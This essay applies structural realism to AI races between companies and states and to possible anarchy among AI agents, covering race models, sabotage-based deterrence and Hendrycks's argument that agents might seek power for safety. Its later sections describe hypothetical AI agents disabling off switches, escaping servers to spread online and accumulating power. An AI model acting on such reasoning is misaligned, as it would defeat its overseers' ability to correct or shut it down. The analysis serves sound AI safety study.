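# AI races between companies and states, and anarchy among AI agents: two uses of realist theory

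## Realist theory and the two competitions it is applied to

Realism is a school of thought in international relations. Realists hold that because states have no authority above them, they must look after their own safety and so compete for power. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply this idea to two competitions. The competitors are states in the claim that "the US and China are in an AI race" and AI systems in the claim that "AIs will compete for power". Either claim could be true while the other is false.

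An AI race is competition among companies or governments to build or control the most capable AI. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction, and its principal is the person, company or state it acts for. Anarchy among AI agents is a condition in which agents deal with one another and no authority can protect them or hold them to agreements. The two competitions could look much alike from outside. For example, an agent might buy computing power on the orders of a principal that wants to get ahead of a rival firm, in which case it is a tool in a race between companies. If it bought the same computing power so that nobody could switch it off, it would be competing for itself.

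### Anarchy and self-help

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) defines anarchy as an ordering principle, meaning that the system consists of independent states with no central authority above them. Realists do not use the word to mean disorder, and an anarchic system can stay peaceful for decades. The opposite of anarchy is hierarchy, where a central authority exists. Under hierarchy, a citizen can call the police after a robbery, and a company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract. Under anarchy, a state that is invaded has no such authority to turn to. It can appeal to other states, which will help if it suits them.

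Realists call the resulting condition self-help, meaning that each state must protect itself because nobody else is bound to do so. States can still form alliances, but Mearsheimer regards them as marriages of convenience. Germany and the Soviet Union joined forces against Poland in 1939 and were at war with each other two years later.

Older realists explained the struggle differently. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) dominated the field after the Second World War, traced it to a natural human urge to dominate. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz instead explained international outcomes by assuming only that the system is anarchic and that states seek to survive. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, kept Waltz's approach in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) but drew a harsher conclusion from it. He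 told Booth, Wheeler and Williams (2006), in *Conversations in International Relations*, that he agreed with Morgenthau that states constantly look for chances to gain power, but did not believe that a built-in will to power was the reason. He wanted a theory in which seeking dominance is rational.

Waltz and Mearsheimer are therefore called structural realists. In a structural argument, an actor's surroundings, rather than its nature or final goals, make it rational to seek power. The theory attracts people thinking about AI because an argument that doesn't rely on human nature might also apply to something that isn't human. Mearsheimer thinks the kind of actor makes no difference.

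### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

Mearsheimer derives his picture of world politics from five assumptions:

1. The system is anarchic.
2. States have some capacity to harm one another. Even without weapons, he remarks, the people of one state could attack those of another with their hands and feet.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions. Mearsheimer is not claiming that states are malign. A neighbour may be reliably benign, but nobody can know this with complete certainty, and its intentions may change.
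4. Survival is the most basic aim of states, which for Mearsheimer means keeping their sovereignty.
5. States are rational in the sense that they think strategically about how to survive. They can still miscalculate, partly because rivals have reasons to hide their strength and their aims.

Mearsheimer says explicitly that none of these assumptions produces competition alone. The assumption about motives is defensive, since it says only that states want to survive. Removing the assumptions one at a time shows how much each contributes. If there were a working authority above states, a threatened state could turn to it for help. If states could not hurt each other, their intentions would hardly matter. If states could see each other's intentions, two peaceful neighbours could leave each other alone. A state indifferent to its own survival would have no reason to arm to protect it, and a state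 that did not reason about its situation might never see the point of arming.

When all five hold, Mearsheimer argues, states fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals. Even allies fear each other. When the Cold War ended, Britain and France had been allies of West Germany for almost forty-five years, but both immediately began to think about the dangers of a united Germany. States seek power because a larger military advantage makes them harder to attack. The safest state is a hegemon, which dominates all the others in its system.

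States in this world do sometimes cooperate, as the superpowers did when they signed arms control agreements during the Cold War. But each side considers who gains more from a deal and worries that the other will cheat. Cheating is especially dangerous in military matters because the cheater may gain enough of an advantage to inflict a decisive defeat. Mearsheimer also warns against comparing this competition to a marketplace, because economic competition does not normally end in mass killing, while war sometimes destroys a state entirely. This difference matters when the theory is applied to companies, whose rivals can usually bankrupt them but not invade them.

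Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, doubted that the five assumptions are enough. He wrote that Waltz and most other realists would find little fault with the list, yet they reach a much milder conclusion. (Mearsheimer sees a bigger gap, since he told his interviewers that Waltz explicitly declines to assume rationality.) Snyder argued that Mearsheimer relies on an unstated premise that great powers value security very highly, far more than Waltz's states do. A state that weighs security against other goods will at some point stop seeking more of it. Mearsheimer answers that nobody can tell how much power is enough, least of all for the future. This seems a good reason for wanting a margin of safety but a weaker one for wanting dominance, since a bid for dominance carries its own dangers. So anyone who applies the argument to a new kind of actor probably has six premises to check, and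 the sixth, how much the actor values its security, concerns the actor rather than its surroundings.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one actor takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. John Herz described this cycle in 1950. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains it by a contrast with domestic life. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only criminals. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended. Jervis argues that the dilemma can trap even states that would all like to keep things as they are. He compares them to the hunters in Rousseau's Stag Hunt, who will eat well if everyone stays at his post but will lose the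 stag if one of them runs after a rabbit. Each hunter's first choice is for everyone to cooperate. His second is to catch a rabbit while the others wait, his third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and his last is to wait while the others chase rabbits. No hunter wants to cheat, but one who doubts the others does better to go after the rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the first two choices are reversed, so actors have reason to defect out of greed as well as fear, and in a game played only once defecting is the rational move.

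In Jervis's view, the severity of the security dilemma depends most on what happens to a state that trusts another and is betrayed. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria could not, because it had strong powers on its borders, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. American officials later disagreed in the same way about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought such a lead meant almost certain catastrophe. States that can survive a betrayal can trust others more, and by arming less they also frighten others less.

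### Defensive and offensive realism

Structural realists disagree about how much power a state should want. Waltz, the leading defensive realist, thought that a sensible state seeks an "appropriate" amount of power and then stops, because the other great powers will combine against one that gets too greedy. Later defensive realists such as Stephen Van Evera went further and argued that states hardly ever gain from war. In Mearsheimer's offensive realism, great powers stop seeking power only at hegemony, although they wait for good opportunities and hold back when they stand to lose too much. The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of his 2001 book, describes the difference in terms borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon: defensive realists expect states to satisfice, meaning to stop when they have enough, and offensive realists expect them to maximise. Mearsheimer cites Imperial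 Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, which all tried to dominate their regions. Waltz has to treat such cases as foolishness, which needs a separate theory of foreign policy to explain it. But all three states were defeated, so while they are decent evidence for Mearsheimer about what great powers do, they are rather better evidence for Waltz about what a state that wants to survive should do. Mearsheimer partly concedes this when he says that defensive realism may be a good normative theory but describes the world badly.

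The security dilemma fits the defensive version better, although Mearsheimer quotes Herz's description of it as a summary of his own theory. Snyder objected that the dilemma concerns states that only want to keep what they have and threaten each other by accident. In Mearsheimer's theory, every great power looks for chances to expand, so the threats are real and the countermeasures justified. A writer who invokes both the security dilemma and Mearsheimer's theory is giving two explanations of the same rivalry that call for different remedies. Reassurance can help when two actors misread each other, but it does much less when each correctly sees the other as a threat.

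### Levels of analysis

Structural realism is one answer to an older question about where to look for the causes of war. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz sorted the possible answers into three "images": human behaviour, the internal structure of states, and international anarchy. He favoured the third, writing that wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them. An essay published by E-International Relations discusses whether anarchy causes war or is only a permissive condition, which lets war happen without producing it. Similarly, a lack of police makes burglary easier, but a burglar still needs a motive. Mearsheimer's other assumptions are meant to supply a reason for aggression, even for actors whose motives are purely defensive.

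The political scientist J. David Singer drew a general warning about method from Waltz's sorting. A level of analysis is the kind of unit an explanation focuses on, such as individuals, organisations, states or the system they form. In *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, Singer (1961) complained that his colleagues moved between levels whenever it suited them, a habit he called "vertical drift". He compared the levels to map projections, each of which distorts something. A scholar who looks at the whole system tends to exaggerate its influence on states and to treat them as identical billiard balls. One who looks at single states tends to exaggerate the differences between them, and often attributes the virtues to their own country and the vices to others. Singer also cautioned that studying only outside pressures and outward behaviour can establish a correlation,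 but that showing the pressure caused the behaviour requires looking inside the state.

The worst mistakes come from reading a finding at one level as a finding at another. Waltz criticised people who explain a country's wars entirely by its domestic politics. The opposite mistake is to infer from the pressures on states that a particular minister or general wants power. Both mistakes have counterparts in AI. That companies are racing is a finding about organisations, and we can't infer from it what goals their models have. Countries have run arms races with missiles, which have no goals. Likewise, if a single model tries to gain resources in a test, that is a finding about one system in one setting. We can't infer from it how thousands of agents would treat each other, with or without an authority over them.

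*“Level of Analysis” and “Unit of Analysis” (2007)* distinguishes what one studies from how one studies it, two questions that writers often confuse. Structural arguments about states and about AI agents are of the same type, since both explain behaviour by the actors' surroundings, but they concern different units. Moving from the AI race to anarchy among AI agents therefore changes the actors while keeping the form of the explanation, which is perhaps why the step is easy to miss. An argument that makes this step needs a premise connecting the two, for instance that competition between companies leads them to build power-seeking AI, or that agents adopt the rivalries of their principals.

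### Three cases side by side

Waltz granted in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory, including his own, no longer applies if the conditions it was designed for have changed. Realists see little sign of such a change among states. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) calls great power competition endemic to the modern system of industrialised nation-states. Companies and AI agents, however, differ from states in several respects. The row on AI agents describes the competition that some writers predict, in which agents seek power to be safe.

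| Case | Who competes | For what | Under what authority | What would end the competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Governments, above all those of great powers | Security, through power relative to rivals; in an AI race, control of the most capable AI | None above them | For realists, only an authority over all of them; a hegemon would end it within its own region |
| AI companies | Firms that build the most capable models | Customers, investment, skilled staff, computing power and a technical lead | The law of the states where they operate; no common authority over rivals in different states | Rules that bind every competitor, a merger, or one firm's lasting dominance |
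| AI agents | AI systems, either for their principals or on their own account | Resources, influence and their own continued operation | In dispute: principals and the law may control them, or no authority may be able to protect them or enforce their agreements | An authority that can do both, or human control firm enough to stop the agents from competing |

The two competitions overlap. A company is a competitor in the AI race and may also be the authority over its own agents, where it can retrain them or switch them off. Two American laboratories answer to the same courts, but an American laboratory and a Chinese one do not, so the race between companies takes place partly under hierarchy and partly under anarchy. It is also unclear what counts as one competitor among AI agents. A thousand running copies of a single model might act as one unit, as a thousand, or as several groups working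 for different principals. Realists rarely face this difficulty, because the boundaries between states are usually clear.

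## How the race among companies and governments works

Competition can push AI developers to take risks that none of them would take alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how this happens, and later modellers still start from it.

### A model of racing and safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities, because their AIs are never used.

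A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster if e is 1. A team could have a high e without hating its rival, because fear of what the rival would do with the AI would also raise e. A realist's worries would enter the model through this fear.

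Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the trailing team must choose a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the trailing team, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader's safety level were any higher, the trailing team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

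With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The trailing team could still win by dropping to 0.3, but a 30% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 60% chance of a success it values at half. The formula gives these results for other gaps:

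| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

The leader wins in every row. The trailing team builds nothing, but it still makes the race dangerous because the leader has to guard against being overtaken. The danger is therefore greatest when the race is close.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that disaster is more likely when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives an average chance of disaster of 50% if neither team knows any capability, even its own, and about 67% if both teams know both capabilities. Teams that know their capabilities are nearly equal cut precautions the most. With five teams, the figures rise to 80%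 and 83%. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skipping precautions. The remedies that follow from the model are to build trust between teams, merge them, or steer research towards approaches where skipping precautions saves little time.

The percentages depend on the assumptions that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit and that the first AI decides the whole outcome, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The finding that safety falls when rivals are closer or fear losing more is more believable than the percentages.

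### Companies under law, states under anarchy

This model has no courts or regulators, which is a fair simplification for states but a poor one for companies in the same country. Waltz compared states under anarchy to firms in a market, but firms in a working state have a government that can restrain all of them at once. If a regulator required every team to keep its safety level at 0.9 or above, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%, however close the race or bitter the rivals, because no team could win with a lower level. Companies can also merge or sign contracts that a court will enforce, although competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

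Losing can also be less dangerous for a company than for a state. The company's investors lose money and its engineers find other jobs, but the law still protects it, whereas a state that loses a race for a decisive weapon may have no protection at all. So one might expect enmity in the model's sense to be lower among companies, except where a company's leaders believe a rival would do something terrible with the technology.

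People inside the industry describe both kinds of pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, but also that not building the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers.

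Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom inside a state, but that this is hard to do beyond its borders. They add that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. A government may therefore have the authority to slow its companies but decline to use it, because it is itself competing with other states under anarchy. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that it may still be good to start with domestic rules and extend them to other countries later. This seems sensible, since domestic rules need no foreign consent, but how strict they can become probably depends on how far behind the government thinks its foreign rivals are.

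### Races that end and rivalries that do not

Realists describe a rivalry with no set end, in which states gain and lose ground for centuries and one that falls behind can catch up or find allies. In the race model, the competition ends when somebody builds the first powerful AI. Which model fits depends on whether superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner lasting dominance.

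*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what a state would need to gain a decisive advantage from AI. AI would have to improve extremely fast, or other states could keep up with the leader or interfere before it finished. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at the leader's mercy. If AI's benefits spread gradually through many economies, as those of the Industrial Revolution did, the first state to build the technology might gain no decisive advantage.

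If both conditions held, the winner could, as Rendall and colleagues write, take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy. That would go beyond anything in Mearsheimer's theory, where even the strongest states dominate only their own region. The race would also be harsher than the rivalry Waltz and Mearsheimer describe, because other states could not combine against the winner, as Waltz expects them to when one state grows too strong, and a state that broke an agreement on its way to victory would not need to fear retaliation in later rounds.

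There are reasons to doubt that the race has a finishing line. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others think spies would soon erode any lead. They also see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The American government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd in an all-out race. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of keeping a general technological advantage over China.

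The belief that the first superintelligence will decide everything could be enough to start a race. If American officials talk and spend as though it will, Chinese officials may feel that they have to respond, even if they had other plans, as in a security dilemma but with a deadline.

### Stopping a race between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* that relies on threats between states. They start from the realist premise of self-help among states and argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. In either case, they expect states to try to stop the project by sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

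The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project. Its agents might then tamper with training data or quietly degrade a training run, as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, the state could openly attack cooling systems or power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state could easily protect itself. Burying a giant data centre would take three to five times as long as building one above ground and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They conclude that the standoff is already the default. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on what each step of escalation means, put large data centres far from cities, and open their projects to inspection.

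The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone would notice. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, so a state must judge from outside when an ordinary training run has become a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted the way missiles can, and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise. They think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they accept that a state might take the risk once a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat of sabotage may therefore be more believable once a crisis has begun than early on,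 when sabotage would be safest.

Katzke and Futerman also start from the vulnerability of large AI projects, but they use it to argue for an agreement. They accept for the sake of argument what advocates of racing believe: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They reply that a rational rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence. If the rival can steal the research, it will keep pace and the race will gain the United States little. If it can't, it has a reason to attack before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they had a good chance of winning, which would require a dangerously close race.

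If AI can give one side a decisive advantage, losing control of it is also more likely, in their view. To surpass every other military and AI system, the AI would have to improve so fast that its developers would have little time to work out how to control it. Even an AI that obeyed its operators would give a small group overwhelming power inside their own country, which weakens the case for racing to defend democracy.

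Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the Stag Hunt that Jervis used to explain the security dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. Inspections could be far from perfect and still create that much confidence.

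These numbers are only illustrative, and changing them can change the game. If racing alone were worth 11 to a state, more than restraint on both sides, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma and trust would not help. Katzke and Futerman describe a troubling case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, an outcome it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its survival would then build the superintelligence, at a 10% risk to the whole human species. Inspections that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, so verification is the main point in dispute.

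Hendrycks and colleagues think that a voluntary moratorium would fail at exactly this point. Militaries want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, each side would suspect the other of secret work, and without the threat of force some states would break their word. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see and inspectors could distinguish from most civilian uses of AI. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less hardware. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to have that effect in the long run. An agreement based on watching data centres would therefore probably be only a temporary solution.

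Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when a pause would serve a state's own interest. They adapted the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in two main ways. First, a state can only pause, with a safety level of 1, or race, with a safety level of 0.85, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Second, the cost of losing control, C, can be larger than the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. The earlier model fixed the value of a disaster at 0, so a team that saw no value in a rival's safe win had to rate that win the same as a disaster. In the new model, such a state can rate a disaster as far worse. The new model also includes the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence.

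Their formulas give thresholds for C when two equally capable states compete in a winner-take-all contest with low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale). If C is below about 1.6, both race. If it is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, each will pause if the other does, which is the trust dilemma again. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8, so a state that expects to live tolerably under a rival's lead has less reason to race.

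The outcome can be worse when the states are unequal. Suppose one state leads by 0.2 and C is 2, with the other settings unchanged. The leader then does best to pause whatever its rival does, while the laggard does best to race, because the leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. It is a problem for anyone who hopes that a responsible leader can calm a race by setting an example.

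A state that "pauses" in this model keeps developing AI, but more slowly and with complete safety, and it can still win. The results therefore support very careful development more than a ban, under which nobody would win. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker and ends with the first superintelligence, although a state that lost might go on to build its own. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters from experts, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes since 2023 as evidence that governments are coming to see C as larger. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government thinks losing control would be, for example, twice as bad as winning would be good, which is the sort of comparison the model requires.

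Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare these dangers with those of older arms races. A state that races may lose, since at most one can win. It may also set off a war, because a race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and leave them unsure who was stronger. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. The third risk is that humans lose control of AI altogether. Racing leaves less time for safety research, promotes secrecy and lets the least cautious developer decide the outcome for everyone.

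Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who advocates racing, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to work on safety. The race model partly supports him, since the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead. But his plan works only if China neither catches up nor attacks, and if the American government uses its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt all of this. They note that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

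They would rather states shared what they learn about safety. No state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing does not require a treaty. If it made precautions easier for everyone, it would reduce the danger even if nobody managed to stop the race.

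### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading companies, slowed down on its own. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to allow time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier in the year that a security breach forced his company to pause training, as Axios reported. In the passage on the delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese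 models.

The effect on the race may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It is small partly because Anthropic's other research continued during those weeks.

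The same essay commits Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

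Anthropic's decision is consistent with the race model, in which a leader gives up part of its advantage for safety. It is evidence that a company can accept some delay without waiting for its rivals. But if Lifland's estimate is about right, the sacrifice was small, and we can infer little from it about what the company would do if safety meant losing the lead.

Amodei's proposals suggest that he doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. He wants laws that would bind every leading company and let the government block dangerous training runs. He rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. American law can prevent American companies,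 but not Chinese ones, from exploiting a competitor's caution.

### AI as a prize or a hazard

Only companies and governments make choices in these models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treat AI as a prize for a team with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s. Their 70% would be the same whether the disaster came from a programming error or from a machine that deliberately deceived its makers. Roussel and colleagues represent an uncontrolled AI by a single number, its cost. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a rival's AI project as something to sabotage. Rendall and colleagues come closest to treating AI as an actor when they warn that a superintelligence might itself rule over states, and they mention reasons why it might seek power. But no race model gives the AI aims of its own or a decision to make. Such models can therefore show that competition makes developers careless,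 but not what AI agents would do to one another.

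## The argument that AI agents would seek power to be safe

The fullest argument that AI agents would compete for power in order to be safe is in Dan Hendrycks's university textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Hendrycks asks whether AI systems' surroundings could push them to seek power even if nobody designed them to. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and is one of the three writers who proposed threats of sabotage to stop a race between states.

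He had made the case more briefly in 2023, arguing that someone who wants only to survive, who may be attacked, and who can't rely on others to strike back at the attacker often has good reason to seek power, even without a lust for it. The argument applies to AI agents Mearsheimer's reply to Morgenthau, who had traced states' pursuit of power to a human lust for it.

### Power as a means to almost any goal

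Hendrycks begins with a simpler idea called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things, such as money, information and power, as means to those goals. Survival is the plainest example. A robot told to make coffee can't make it if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, although nobody gave it a wish to live. The argument doesn't require rivals, since a robot alone in a building would have the same reason to disable a timer set to turn it off.

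Hendrycks doubts that this shows much. If power means the ability to achieve many kinds of goals, it is nearly true by definition that power helps to achieve them. An agent has reason to seek power only if the benefit is worth the effort. A robot told to fetch milk quickly would be late if it tried to get rich first. A driver who hates traffic could become president and travel by motorcade, but would do better to avoid rush hour. Others may also combine against an agent that seeks too much power, as states do, and the agent's own values may rule out the methods it would need. Sometimes an agent's best option is even to shut itself down. An AI guarding a database might turn off the server that both run on to keep out an intruder, trusting its operators to restart it later.

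He concludes that AIs may often not seek power by nature, and then turns to surroundings that might force them to.

### Five premises

The structural argument has two main premises, about protection and survival, and three minor ones. Hendrycks adapts them all from structural realism:

1. Some AI agents have no higher authority to protect them, so they are in a condition of self-help.
2. These agents aim to preserve themselves.
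3. They can be harmed. Hackers could destroy them, for example.
4. They are rational and have long-term goals.
5. They are uncertain about one another's intentions, and cannot credibly promise to act peacefully.

If all five hold, Hendrycks argues, AI agents are in much the same position as states that seek power for their own security. They could seek it defensively, by building up their own strength, or offensively, by weakening agents that might threaten them. He stresses that seeking power need not mean seeking dominance. He expects agents, like states, to be more tempted by dominance when attack is easier than defence.

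Hendrycks's premises are nearly the same as Mearsheimer's, but they need different support. Realists can point out that there is no world government and that states have armies and usually defend their independence. Hendrycks has to argue that the premises could become true of AI agents, and he claims only that they may become true of some agents in some circumstances.

The survival premise changes the most when the argument is applied to AI agents instead of states. In Hendrycks's summary of realism, states put survival above every other aim, but he expects AI agents to preserve themselves mainly because they need to survive to achieve their other goals. (He also suggests that selection could make self-preserving agents more common.) An agent that wants to survive only so that it can finish a task should give up its survival when the task requires it, so its motive is weaker than the one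 realists attribute to states. Hendrycks's version therefore seems to need the premise that Snyder found missing from Mearsheimer's list, that the actors value their security very highly.

The requirement of long-term goals also matters more than its place among the minor premises suggests. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay on when an AI would find it rational to seize power, describes an agent that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. If taking over the world would take longer than that, the agent has nothing to gain from trying. The same applies to smaller plans for gaining power, although many would take less time.

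### When an AI might have no protection

Hendrycks gives four examples of situations in which no authority would protect an AI agent:

- The agent is outside the control of any company or government. It would not necessarily have rights, and would be responsible for its own security.
- The agent is involved in crime. Asking the authorities for protection could put its existence at risk, so it might build up power of its own, as crime syndicates do.
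- The agent exists in unstable conditions. A competitor might destroy the company that runs it, or a world war or an extremely lethal pandemic might leave nobody able to protect it. The agent might then break out of its servers and spread across the internet, where no one would control it.
- The agent advises political leaders or helps to run armed forces. Hendrycks expects such agents to seek power for the same reasons as states.

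Uncontrolled agents fit the self-help premise best. The criminal agent is an odder case, because an authority exists but the agent can't safely turn to it. The criminals it works for may still protect it to some extent. A company's ruin is a weaker example, at least in a country with working courts. A valuable model is an asset that creditors would want to keep or sell, so the AI might lose its owner without being in danger.

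In the example of advisers and armed forces, the state is the actor that lacks protection. An AI could help a government strengthen its army without caring whether it will still be running next year. To compete with other AIs for its own safety, it would have to adopt the state's insecurity as its own or have something of its own to fear. Hendrycks doesn't explain how either would happen, so the argument lacks a premise connecting rivalry between states to anarchy among AI agents.

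### What could reduce the pressure

Hendrycks adds that the five conditions "may not hold at all times", and he suggests ways to weaken some of them. Research on transparency, or how to understand what happens inside a model, might let AIs verify each other's intentions. Research on control might let them commit credibly to not attacking one another. Better shared defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons would make attacks less rewarding, so agents that sought power would be less likely to seek dominance. He also thinks other theories of when rational agents seek power could suggest further remedies.

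This list omits the most direct remedy, an authority that protects AI agents. That is a little surprising, since Hendrycks himself observes that citizens with a reliable police force have less reason to defend themselves.

Some of these aims may also conflict. *AI Neorealism*, a forum post about threats to human survival, describes a security dilemma that could arise between militaries that use AI if new technology favours attackers and AIs cannot make credible commitments to each other. Corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction from the people in charge of it, is one possible reason they cannot. An AI's promise is less credible if its owner can later overrule it. The control that makes an AI safer for its owner could therefore make other AIs less able to trust it, unless the owner can make the promise on its behalf.

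### Seeking power with and without rivals

Instrumental convergence and the structural argument both imply that AI agents would seek power, but they are strongest in opposite conditions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how much we can predict from instrumental convergence about an agent whose final goals are unknown. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He proves that, under some precise definitions of this idea, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the more powerful of two positions. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power under these definitions.

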